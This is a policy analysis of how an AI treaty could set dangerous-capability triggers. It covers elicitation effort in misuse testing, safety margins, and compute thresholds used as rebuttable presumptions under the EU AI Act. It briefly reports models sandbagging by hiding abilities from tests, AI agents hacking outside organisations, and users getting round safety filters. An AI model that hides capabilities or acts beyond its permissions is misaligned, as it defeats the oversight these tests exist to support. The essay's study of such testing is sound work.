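A test that assumes a strong misuser can also exaggerate the danger from a weak one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models helped 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

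The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the models gave no significant advantage.

The models may still have helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the tasks on average. After combining the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight disadvantage and a sizeable benefit.

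So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial with such low completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the increase. The result is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

The novices also got less out of the models than an expert might have. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences or materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

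Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. Models have also improved since. When SecureBio gave early versions of GPT-5.5 its written biology tests in April 2026, the model outscored every human expert. This doesn't prove that novices would now succeed in a laboratory, because the mid-2025 models also did very well on written tests and the novices using them still struggled.

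The choice of task matters as much as the choice of person. Zhang cites a trial from March 2026 in which novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only the internet. A regulator relying on that trial would probably think AI helped novices a great deal, while one relying on Hong and colleagues would see little sign that it helped.

### Whose capability should count?

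The gpt-oss study and the laboratory trial both concerned biological misuse, but they assumed very different misusers. Zhang's six attributes make the differences easier to see.

| Attribute | OpenAI's imagined adversary | Hong and colleagues' participants |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Strong knowledge of machine learning | Four hours of training in using AI |
| Knowledge of the field | Enough to collect specialist data | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience |
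| Organisation | Not specified | Each person worked alone |
| Infrastructure | Powerful software for reinforcement learning | A fully equipped laboratory |
| Money | At least $1 million for computing | The study supplied the materials |
| Time | Not specified | Eight weeks |

The study in which the adversary could change the model required no laboratory work, and Hong's novices did their laboratory work with a model they couldn't change. Neither study tested the combination that Tse and colleagues worry about, in which an expert team modifies a model and a novice downloads it. A specially trained model might have given Hong's participants better advice, or they might have failed anyway because they couldn't handle the equipment.

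A model sometimes helps weaker misusers more than it helps the strongest one. A government with its own virologists, for example, can get the best performance out of a model but may learn little from it. Google DeepMind similarly says in its safety policy, which Zhang quotes, that actors with low to medium resources would probably gain the most help with weapons of mass destruction but are unlikely to seriously threaten the security of the model's weights.

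A treaty could therefore specify two people for each red line, one who prepares the model and one who uses it. For biological weapons, when the weights are published, testers would match the strongest group likely to modify the model, then measure how much the modified version helps a less skilled user. For attacks on networks, the same person could do both, because a model that works alone needs little from its user. If the developer keeps the weights secure, the person preparing the model would have only the access that outsiders can buy.

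### What companies promise

Few companies explain in their policies why their testing would match a real attacker's effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, assessed 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a policy explained why the company's elicitation methods were comprehensive enough to match those of potential threat actors.

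| Score for justifying elicitation effort | Companies |
|---|---|
| 90% | OpenAI |
| 75% | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| 50% | G42, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| 25% | Amazon |
| 0% | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

These percentages are grades for written commitments, and a company's actual testing may be more or less thorough than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues also had to use their own judgement in grading. Even so, the table suggests that companies disagree about whether they need to show that they test as thoroughly as an attacker would.

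Magic scored zero even though Zhang's survey contains a precise description of its imagined attacker, who has $1 million and three months. Magic did not explain how its own tests match that budget and time. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that they should match realistic attackers but gave no figures. A treaty would need both a defined attacker and a record of what the testers did to match it.

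Attackers' resources also change. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for monitoring risks outside the model, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation. Falling prices would cause the same problem for a treaty that specified an attacker with $1 million as for a test budget set in dollars.

### Cost and the lack of a stopping point

Worst-case testing that matches OpenAI's imagined adversary could cost a million dollars or more in computing, plus the wages of the experts who prepare the data and check the results. A company that can train a frontier model can afford this, since fine-tuning costs far less than training. The company could also avoid the expense by accepting the treaty's duties without a test. If a cheap test shows that a model has crossed the line, nobody needs an expensive one, so only a developer that wants to show its model is below the line would have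 to pay for the full effort.

Critics can also object that testers would never be allowed to stop, because someone can always imagine a richer or cleverer attacker. Wallace and colleagues' choice of adversary suggests a reasonable limit. Testers don't have to match an organisation that could train an equivalent model from scratch, because it gains much less from the published weights. The limit would move as training became cheaper, but the published weights would matter less once more organisations could build something similar.

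METR's biology start-up shows that this limit leaves a gap, because a company might be unable to build gpt-oss but still able to improve it more than OpenAI's testers did. A treaty could treat such heavy retraining as creating a new model and require the start-up to test it before publishing it. That would work for a law-abiding company but not for a criminal group. Even testers who match an attacker's budget may miss a method that the attacker finds.

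### The danger of building the harmful version

If a worst-case test succeeds, the testers have built a model that can do what the treaty is meant to prevent. Somebody could steal it, or learn from the published report how to make another. OpenAI kept the weights of its adversarial models private and described the training only in general terms. Wallace and colleagues thought the benefits of openness about the method outweighed the risk of giving ideas to attackers.

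When a developer is about to publish the original weights, the test adds little danger, because capable attackers could soon build a similar version themselves. The objection is stronger when the developer plans to keep the weights private, because the test then creates a dangerous model that might otherwise never exist.

Testers can reduce the danger by using harmless substitute tasks, as Wallace and colleagues did in most of their evaluations. But fine-tuning on a substitute can miss what a model could do on the real task, as it sometimes did in the contest over hidden capabilities. A treaty might therefore allow testers to train on the dangerous task itself, but only on isolated computers, and require them to delete the modified weights afterwards. Rival states would find this hard to accept, because a government that had trained a model to attack networks would have little reason to delete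 it, and its rival could not easily check whether it had.

### Smaller developers and states

A large company can use its own training software and specialists to attack its own model, but a small one may have neither. If the same test applied to everyone, small developers might stop publishing weights. This would hurt people who depend on open models, including hospitals that can't send patient data abroad and speakers of languages that large companies neglect.

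Tse and colleagues would scale the duties to the model's capabilities. Models that exceed the best closed models would face the most intensive testing and outside audits, those about equal would face standard tests, and those well below the frontier would need only simplified tests. Developers could also release models in stages. Z.AI, for example, first gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened it to more users, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

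Small states might have to trust a test that they couldn't afford to repeat. They could share a laboratory and its costs, or ask for the testers' records and look for obvious omissions, such as not fine-tuning the model when an attacker could.

Lighter duties for weaker models also carry a risk, because a model well below the best of 2026 may be more capable than anything that existed in 2024. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if each added little to the one before. A treaty that exempts weaker models from full testing therefore needs a fixed cut-off, such as 10 of the 40 practice networks.

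## Can a safety margin cover what testers missed?

A treaty can allow for methods that testers miss by setting the score that triggers its duties below the level of capability it is meant to prevent. The gap between the two is the safety margin. If a test underestimates a model by less than this margin, the duties still begin before the model reaches that level.

The margin has to cover the elicitation gap on the day of the test, plus whatever better elicitation adds before the next test. If the developer keeps training the model between tests, the margin also has to cover the gains from that training.

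### Working out the size

In an invented example, a treaty is meant to stop the release of models that can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Experts think that methods nobody tried in the test might double the length of task a model can complete. They also think that six months of better scaffolds, the time until the next test, might add half again. Together, these could triple the measured result, so the trigger belongs at:

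40 ÷ (2 × 1.5) ≈ 13 hours

Small changes in the estimates move the trigger a long way. The last two rows assume that scaffolds improve at a steady rate.

| Change | Missed methods multiply the result by | Later scaffolds multiply it by | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 13.3 hours |
| Factor for missed methods doubles | 4 | 1.5 | 6.7 hours |
| Factor for later scaffolds doubles | 2 | 3 | 6.7 hours |
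| Next test after three months | 2 | 1.22 | 16.3 hours |
| Next test after a year | 2 | 2.25 | 8.9 hours |

The two gains may overlap, because next year's scaffold may mostly do what a better prompt would have done today. The combined factor might then be 2.2 instead of 3, which would raise the trigger to 18 hours. Measurement error, however, is a reason to set the trigger lower. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, just below the 13-hour trigger, but its confidence interval went up to 66 hours. The treaty would have to specify whether the estimate or the upper bound counts.

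A safety margin that lowers the trigger from 40-hour tasks to 13-hour tasks would make a developer take on the treaty's duties a little under six months earlier. This assumes that the length of task new models can complete keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, as it did recently.

### Margins that companies have used

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, set a numerical margin in effective compute, which is roughly the training compute a model would have needed to reach its level of capability without any improvement in training techniques. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of 6 below the level of concern, and it promised to test again after every 4-fold increase in effective compute.

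Suppose the level of concern is 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm goes off at 100. A model just below 100 passes and can grow to almost 400 before the next test, which leaves a factor of only 1.5 for anything the testers missed. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, so missing one could have used up that margin.

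Anthropic didn't rely on the buffer alone. It counted a model as dangerous if extra work costing less than 1% as much as training could bring out dangerous capabilities. It also promised to retest every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If tests showed that a model on sale had dangerous capabilities, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and check how existing ones were using it. It expected that the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

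In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the 6-fold buffer because, according to the changelog in its current policy, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, since frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. The table shows that a longer interval calls for a larger margin, but the new policy set no numerical margin. It required the company to argue that each model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold and to estimate informally how further research might improve the model's results. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the revision, calls the old clause on under-elicited models slightly better than its replacement.

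Google DeepMind's safety policy took an approach similar to that of Anthropic's early policy. Its February 2025 version paired early-warning tests with "alert thresholds", set so that a model would reach them before the critical level, even if it reached that level between two rounds of testing.

METR has tried to base the margin on measurements. It ran its GPT-4 experiment partly to inform the "safety margin" that evaluators should add for later improvements.

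METR says the results allow only very rough estimates of what further elicitation would add. The margin needed also depends heavily on which version is tested. A factor of about 1.3 would have covered METR's own additions to the released GPT-4, while a tester who had only the raw model would have needed a factor of almost 8.

### Acting without proof of a crossing

A rule can also create a margin by requiring safeguards unless the developer can rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included filters against dangerous requests, access controls and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

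Anthropic had narrowed the security part of those safeguards on 14 May. They no longer had to protect the model weights against sophisticated insiders, or against any insider working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and much less from theft. The change may have been sensible, but it shows that a company can act early on a trigger and reduce what the trigger requires in the same month.

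The second case is the threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as in two years at the earlier rate. If a normal year brought a 9-fold gain in effective compute, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

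On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic had not observed the doubling in its current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain.

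Counting expected progress in an assessment provides a safety margin in time. Test scores reveal a speed-up only after the research behind it is over, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously missed an acceleration until after it happened. Its August risk report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Even a 5% margin would have been enough to justify acting, because the result was so close to 2.

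In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help other developers move faster. Zinner adds that the prospectus doesn't specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

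This matters less when a developer itself declares that it has met a threshold, since it has little reason to take on duties that don't apply to it. It would matter a great deal if one state accused another based on a forecast, because the accuser would have to prove something that hadn't happened yet, using evidence held by the accused.

### How testing quality affects the margin

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how tests fall behind the systems they measure. It places danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. In the model, tests can underestimate a system's danger but never overestimate it. The detection rate, k, describes how well the tests cover each part of the scale. If k is constant, the tests underestimate danger by about 1/k on average.

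Their two main scenarios correspond to detection rates of 0.5 and 2. If dangerous capability rises by one unit per period, the weaker tests detect the crossing about 1.5 periods late on average, when they detect it, and the stronger tests detect it about 0.5 periods late.

A margin changes this by moving the trigger below 5. If the trigger is m units lower, the chance that the tests have set it off by the time the system really reaches 5 is:

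1 − e^(−k × m)

| Margin (m) | Weaker tests (k = 0.5) | Stronger tests (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 86% |
| 2 | 63% | 98% |
| 3 | 78% | More than 99% |

A larger margin can therefore make up for weaker testing, and vice versa. Tests with four times the detection rate need only a quarter of the margin for the same protection. The formula also shows why negotiators shouldn't set the margin at the average underestimate. The weaker tests underestimate by about 2 units on average, and a margin of 2 would give a timely warning only 63% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes a margin three times as large. In the 40-hour example, the factor of 2 for missed methods should therefore be a pessimistic estimate, not the most likely one.

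Bova and colleagues also tried scenarios in which testing becomes much worse above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests. With the weaker tests, the chance of never detecting the crossing then rose from just under 10% to about 40%. When they put the threshold in the poorly tested range, the chance exceeded 80% even with the stronger tests. A margin can help by moving the trigger to where the tests still work. In May 2026, METR's time-horizon measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, so METR could not have tested directly for a 40-hour threshold, but it could have tested for a 13-hour trigger.

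The numbers in these scenarios are illustrative, and real dangers don't lie on a single scale. The model also assumes that tests never give false alarms, which makes large margins look better than they are.

### Measurement error in a nuclear treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a related problem in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (150,000 tons of TNT). Weapon designers couldn't predict yields exactly, so a test planned for 150 kilotons might exceed the limit by accident.

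According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet side suggested a "mistakes" understanding in the spring of 1974, and the two governments discussed it that autumn and again in 1976. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explains that the understanding they reached allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Either side could ask for consultations about a breach.

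American officials also wanted measures to make yields above the limit less likely, according to a record published by the US State Department. One way is to plan tests with lower yields. If yields could come out 20% above the prediction, a government would plan no test above 125 kilotons (150 ÷ 1.2), the same calculation as in the 40-hour example.

The other side had a harder job, because it had to estimate the yield from a distance. Critics quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a legal test of 150 kilotons might look like 300. A government that protested every reading above 150 could therefore have accused its rival over a test of 80 kilotons, while one that waited for a reading above 300 could have missed a test of 550.

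According to FAS, both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but the treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after they agreed on additional verification that June. They still needed better measurement, even though they tolerated small mistakes.

An AI treaty could copy the idea of agreeing in advance how to treat honest errors. If a new scaffold pushed a model over the threshold after a proper test, the developer's state might avoid a finding of breach by reporting it promptly. But an AI treaty needs its allowance for error below the threshold, where it makes the trigger stricter, rather than above it as in nuclear testing. Predictions of nuclear yield could be wrong in either direction, and a test that came out too large was over in a moment. AI tests mostly underestimate capability, and a model stays available once its weights are public.

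### Disputes over the number

No experiment shows that 3 is the right factor, so a developer could fairly call it arbitrary. It might also be too small. With a line at 50% and a factor of 3, the trigger would have been at about 17%. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 5% on buffer overflows, so it would still have passed as safe, yet Project Naptime later raised its score to 100%. Leaving out the margin is no less arbitrary, because it means assuming that testers miss nothing and that methods never improve.

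Governments would also bargain over the factor. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation recalls expecting a limit of 100, 200 or 300 kilotons, and leaving the figure to the two countries' leaders. A margin would make an agreement less transparent than a single limit, because a state could accept a strict limit in public and then weaken it in technical talks by arguing for a smaller factor. The parties could make this harder by agreeing on how to choose the factor before they agree on a number. For example, they might use one of the largest gains that later teams achieved on older models at the same kind of task.

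False alarms are the most serious drawback of a safety margin, because a government that has seen several may stop acting on warnings. Bova and colleagues describe how developers may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then work to justify the dismissal, perhaps with new tests designed to do so. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if an alarm proved too cautious, the company would pause training, confirm that the model was not close to dangerous, and write new tests before continuing. Such a pause is expensive, which gives a developer a strong reason to find that the alarm was false.

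Milder consequences reduce this pressure. By November 2026, Anthropic was no longer bound by its pledge to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. It had replaced the pledge with more flexible responses in February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. When the AI research threshold was met, Anthropic planned security research, externally reviewed risk reports and closer monitoring of its own AI development. Declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast therefore had much milder consequences than it would have had under the old pledge. A treaty could likewise attach different duties to the two levels. A developer would have to notify other states and protect the weights at 13 hours, but would have to hold back the model only at 40 hours.

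A margin can also encourage lax testing. If the trigger is at 13 hours, a developer whose model would reach 15 with fine-tuning has a reason to skip the fine-tuning and report 11. The margin then covers a gap that the developer created on purpose, which leaves less of it for methods that nobody knew about. Parties could make the margin depend on testing effort. A developer that fine-tuned the model, used the best available scaffold and let others inspect the records would get the 13-hour trigger, while one that tested with a plain prompt would get a trigger of 6.7 hours, and the 11-hour result would be well above that trigger.

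## Can training compute create a presumption that tests rebut?

A safety margin still depends on a test score, so a developer whose test is bad enough can stay below even a strict trigger. A treaty could instead start from the compute used to train the model, which is much easier to measure than what the model can do. If training used more than a set number of operations (FLOP), the law would presume that the model has the dangerous capability. The developer or its home state would have to show otherwise, using tests that meet a required standard.

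Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that holds unless the affected party disproves it. English courts, for example, presume that a person is dead after seven years without news of them, but the presumption fails if the person is found alive.

Suppose the invented treaty presumed that every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could break into 20 of the 40 practice networks. A developer would gain nothing by skipping the tests, because the treaty's duties would still apply. But it could escape them with a poorly run test if inspectors accepted any low score as a rebuttal, so the treaty would also have to set a minimum standard for rebuttal tests.

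### The presumption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already uses a presumption of this kind. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

Imagine a company that plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula that works for many language models:

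Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. The company could also estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 35 days, perform about the same number of operations.

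Because the company can make this estimate before training starts, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%. A company that estimated 0.8 × 10²⁵ in good faith could therefore use 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still have made an acceptable estimate.

*Article 52* lets the company submit arguments with its notification that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers that the extra duties address. Under the guidelines, the company bears the burden of proof, and the test is whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The company can submit benchmark results and details of the model's design and training data, but it can't rely on safeguards such as filters, because they don't remove the model's underlying capability.

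The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the company, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject them, the company may see a draft of the decision and respond first. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

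Two features of this procedure would cause trouble in a treaty. The benchmark results may be forecasts, so a company can try to rebut the presumption before anyone has tested the finished model. The guidelines also don't specify how much elicitation the results must reflect. That omission matters less in the EU, where the question is whether a model is among the most advanced. A company can show that its model is far behind the leaders on many tests even if each score is a few points too low. It is harder to show that a model can't break into a network, because one missed method could reverse the conclusion.

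Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, which can supplement or amend parts of a law without a full new legislative process. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation guide that the Parliament keeps up to date, the Digital Omnibus regulation amended the Act in May 2026, but neither Article 51 nor Article 52 is marked as amended.

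The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before that date, according to Stan's earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). They would have to check any serious rebuttal on top of their other work.

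In the first enforcement case under its AI rules, the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from late November, describes questions to the two companies about those incidents but mentions no dispute over a model's classification. It is therefore still unclear how strictly the Commission would judge a rebuttal.

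### How good must a rebuttal test be?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence, shows how much a failed test should count. If 300 of 1,000 models above the compute line had the dangerous capability, the chance that a particular model had it would be 30% before any test. This example assumes that the test has no false positives, so a model without the capability never passes.

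A test that detects the capability 60% of the time finds it in 180 of the 300 models that have it and misses it in 120. The 700 models without the capability also test negative, so about 15% of the models that test negative (120 of 820) are dangerous. A test that detects the capability 90% of the time misses only 30 models, which lowers that share to about 4% (30 of 730).

If p is the chance before the test and d is the detection rate, the chance that a model has the capability despite failing is:

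p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

Negotiators can turn the formula around, choosing the risk they will accept and working out how good the test must be.

| Chance before the test | Detection rate needed to get below 5% | Detection rate needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 91% |
| 30% | 88% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 70% | 98% | 99.6% |

A remaining risk of 5% might be acceptable if the rebuttal only frees a developer from reporting duties. Even 1% may be too much if the rebuttal allows the developer to publish the weights of a model that might help attack hospitals. If the initial risk is 30%, a test needs a detection rate of about 90% to rebut the presumption for milder duties and about 98% to lift a ban on release, so a 60% detection rate is too low for either.

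A second test helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If two independent tests with 60% detection rates both find nothing, the risk falls from 30% to about 6%. If both teams use the same scaffold and overlook the same method, the second test may add almost nothing.

The estimated chance, before testing, that a model has the capability should also depend on how much compute the developer used to train it. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is probably less capable than one trained with 10²⁷, so clearing it should take less evidence. When the European Commission considers a company's arguments, it takes into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, but it doesn't put numbers on this.

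Detection rates are hard to establish. Researchers could estimate one by hiding capabilities in a set of models and counting how often a testing team finds them without being told which models to suspect. To show with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 88%, the team would have to find the hidden capability in 24 models out of 24. For a rate of at least 98%, it would need 149 out of 149. In the contest over sandbagging, fine-tuning restored the full performance of both models that were hiding abilities, but a method that worked only a quarter of the time would have a 6% chance of doing the same.

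For now, a treaty might have to require specific work, such as fine-tuning on the dangerous task and a second attempt by another team, and accept that work as the best available substitute for a measured rate. Developers' descriptions of their tests suggest that many would not meet this requirement. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that OpenAI calls its evaluations of GPT-6 Astra "a lower bound", which is not enough to rebut the presumption.

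### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the main argument for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They rely on scaling laws, the regular pattern in which models predict with fewer errors as developers use more computing to train them. Fewer errors tend to go with greater capability, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training, when the model can't yet be tested. Companies that rent out computing can help outsiders check the figure without revealing how the model works.

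They also think the threshold is hard to evade. A developer can stay below it by using less compute, but the same methods will then usually produce a weaker model. Because compute costs money, the threshold mostly exempts small companies.

Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. Crossing the compute threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and capability tests should then help decide which safeguards a model needs. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary, which is close to a rebuttable presumption.

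### What compute misses

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role thresholds can play as a first filter. They accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous and that some trained with a great deal could be harmless.

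Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, shows how the proxy can fail. Under the EU guidelines, a company must usually count the compute the larger model used to produce unpublished training data, but not the compute used to train that model. Suppose the larger model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and producing the data and training the smaller model took 2 × 10²⁴. The smaller model would be far below the threshold even if it had learned most of what the larger one could do.

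Reinforcement learning raises the question of which training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the initial large training run, because the scaling laws describe that run. They say that later fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute and that developers repeat it too often to measure it every time. Developers now use much more compute on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, so this argument is weaker than it was in 2024. The EU guidelines count all training that contributes to a model's capabilities, which includes reinforcement learning but makes the total harder to check.

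Training compute does not measure the capability that users add later through extra attempts or better scaffolds. A compute threshold can allow for these gains only by being set lower, much as a safety margin lowers the test score that triggers a duty.

Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that amount halved each year, a capability that took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at first would take 4 × 10²⁴ two years later. A treaty meant to prevent a fixed danger would then have to lower its threshold. The EU might have to raise its threshold, because its definition compares models with the most advanced ones. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, which would multiply it by 64 in three years. A growing number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP might then be well behind the frontier, and their developers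 would have good grounds to rebut the presumption.

### Where governments and researchers have drawn the line

The United States had its own compute threshold until 2025, when the government revoked an executive order requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes much lower thresholds and a ban on training above one of them.

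| Rule | Training compute | Consequence above the line |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | The company reports to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
| Draft treaty, upper limit | 10²⁴ | The training is banned |
| Draft treaty, lower limit | 10²² | The training is monitored |

The draft treaty's upper limit is about three times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A limit this low leaves room for improvements made after training. If inexpensive enhancements were worth a 20-fold increase in training compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the treaty bans the training itself above the limit, a developer would have no finished model to test in order to rebut the presumption.

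A fixed limit avoids arguments about elicitation, but it prohibits models that might be harmless. A rebuttable presumption is easier on developers and gives them a reason to improve their tests, but the arguments return whenever a developer contests the presumption. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong clearance could do. If parties fear that one mistake could be irreversible, and no test comes near a 98% detection rate, a fixed limit is more defensible.

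### Divided experts

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024. The team included researchers from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD's AI policy group. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not all of them rated every statement.

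| Statement about training compute thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| They should not be used alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Companies above one should carry out further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| They should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

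The statement about defining some thresholds by compute divided the experts more than any other. Private-sector experts also leaned slightly against using compute to decide which systems need further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79). Private companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, though their staff may also know more about how easily developers could get round a threshold.

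The experts were more favourable to capability thresholds, with an average of 1.13, but they also agreed that the limits of current tests made such thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56). Compute is relatively easy to verify but capability tests are more relevant, which may explain why so many experts wanted several kinds of threshold.

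The survey is two years old and predates most reasoning models. Schuett and colleagues also caution that asking about compute thresholds may have suggested to participants that such thresholds were desirable. The results are better evidence of what experts disagreed about than of which policy is right.

### Tests that catch models below the line

A treaty can also exempt models below the compute line unless a test shows that they have the triggering capability. This would catch a distilled model, or a small one that a new scaffold had made much more capable. It also relies on tests to prove that a capability exists, which is what they do best.

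The AI Act has a version of this reverse route. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of high-impact models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, whose independent experts started work in June 2026. The duties begin when the Commission notifies the company of its decision. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

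The weak point is how the Commission would find out about such a model. Under the guidelines, the current duty to notify depends on compute, or on modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A company that builds an unusually capable small model from scratch doesn't have to report it, so the Commission relies on the panel, its own staff or outsiders to notice it.

Testing every small model would also produce many false alarms unless somebody checked the successes. Suppose 1,000 models are below the line and ten have the dangerous capability. A test with a 60% detection rate finds six of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, perhaps because their training data contained the answers or a set-up mistake made the task easier, that adds about 20 models. Only six of the 26 flagged models, or 23%, are dangerous. A finding against a small model should therefore require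 a second successful run and a check of the records for leaked answers and other shortcuts.

The invented treaty could combine both directions as follows:

| | The model solves 20 or more tasks | The model solves fewer than 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the compute line | The duties apply | The duties apply unless the test meets the standard for rebuttal |
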